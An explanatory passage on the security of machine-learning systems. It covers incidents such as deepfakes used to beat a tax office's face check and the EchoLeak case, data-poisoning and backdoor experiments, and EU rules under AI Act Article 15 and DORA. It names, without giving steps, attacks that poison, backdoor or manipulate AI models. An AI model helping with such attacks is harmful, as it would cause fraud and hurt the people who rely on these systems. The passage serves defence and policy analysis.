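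For most other institutions, the known incidents support the argument. Thieves in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that registering people in person and issuing them with digital keys would have protected the office better than improving its face-recognition model. EchoLeak, the false login screen in Vincent and the theft of Drift's tokens all depended on failures of ordinary software security. A law firm that can't retrain its supplier's model, as is usually the case, can still decide which files the model may open.

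The argument is weaker for poisoning. Raff and colleagues estimate, from their own judgement, that the chance of such an attack is close to zero for the average company, and suggest that an attacker who has to modify a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues show that an attacker may not need to modify much. Securing the surrounding system also can't help when the attacker's goal is the model's decision itself, such as approving a payment.

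### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns next. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test.

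The high-risk list in the 2024 text includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help judges to interpret the law. It expressly leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, and face checks that only confirm a person's identity. A law firm's contract-review system isn't on the list either. Article 15 will therefore cover a bank's loan model but not its fraud detector.

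It doesn't apply to the loan model yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amending regulation adopted in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement, but only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

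Banks in the EU already have broader duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025. They must manage the risks from their computer systems and suppliers, test those systems regularly and report major incidents to their supervisors. The most important institutions must also let hired testers imitate real attackers, normally at least every three years. These rules cover a fraud detector as part of the bank's technology but set no special requirements for machine learning. A bank could pass a test of whether intruders can break into its network and still not know how many altered payments its detector would approve.
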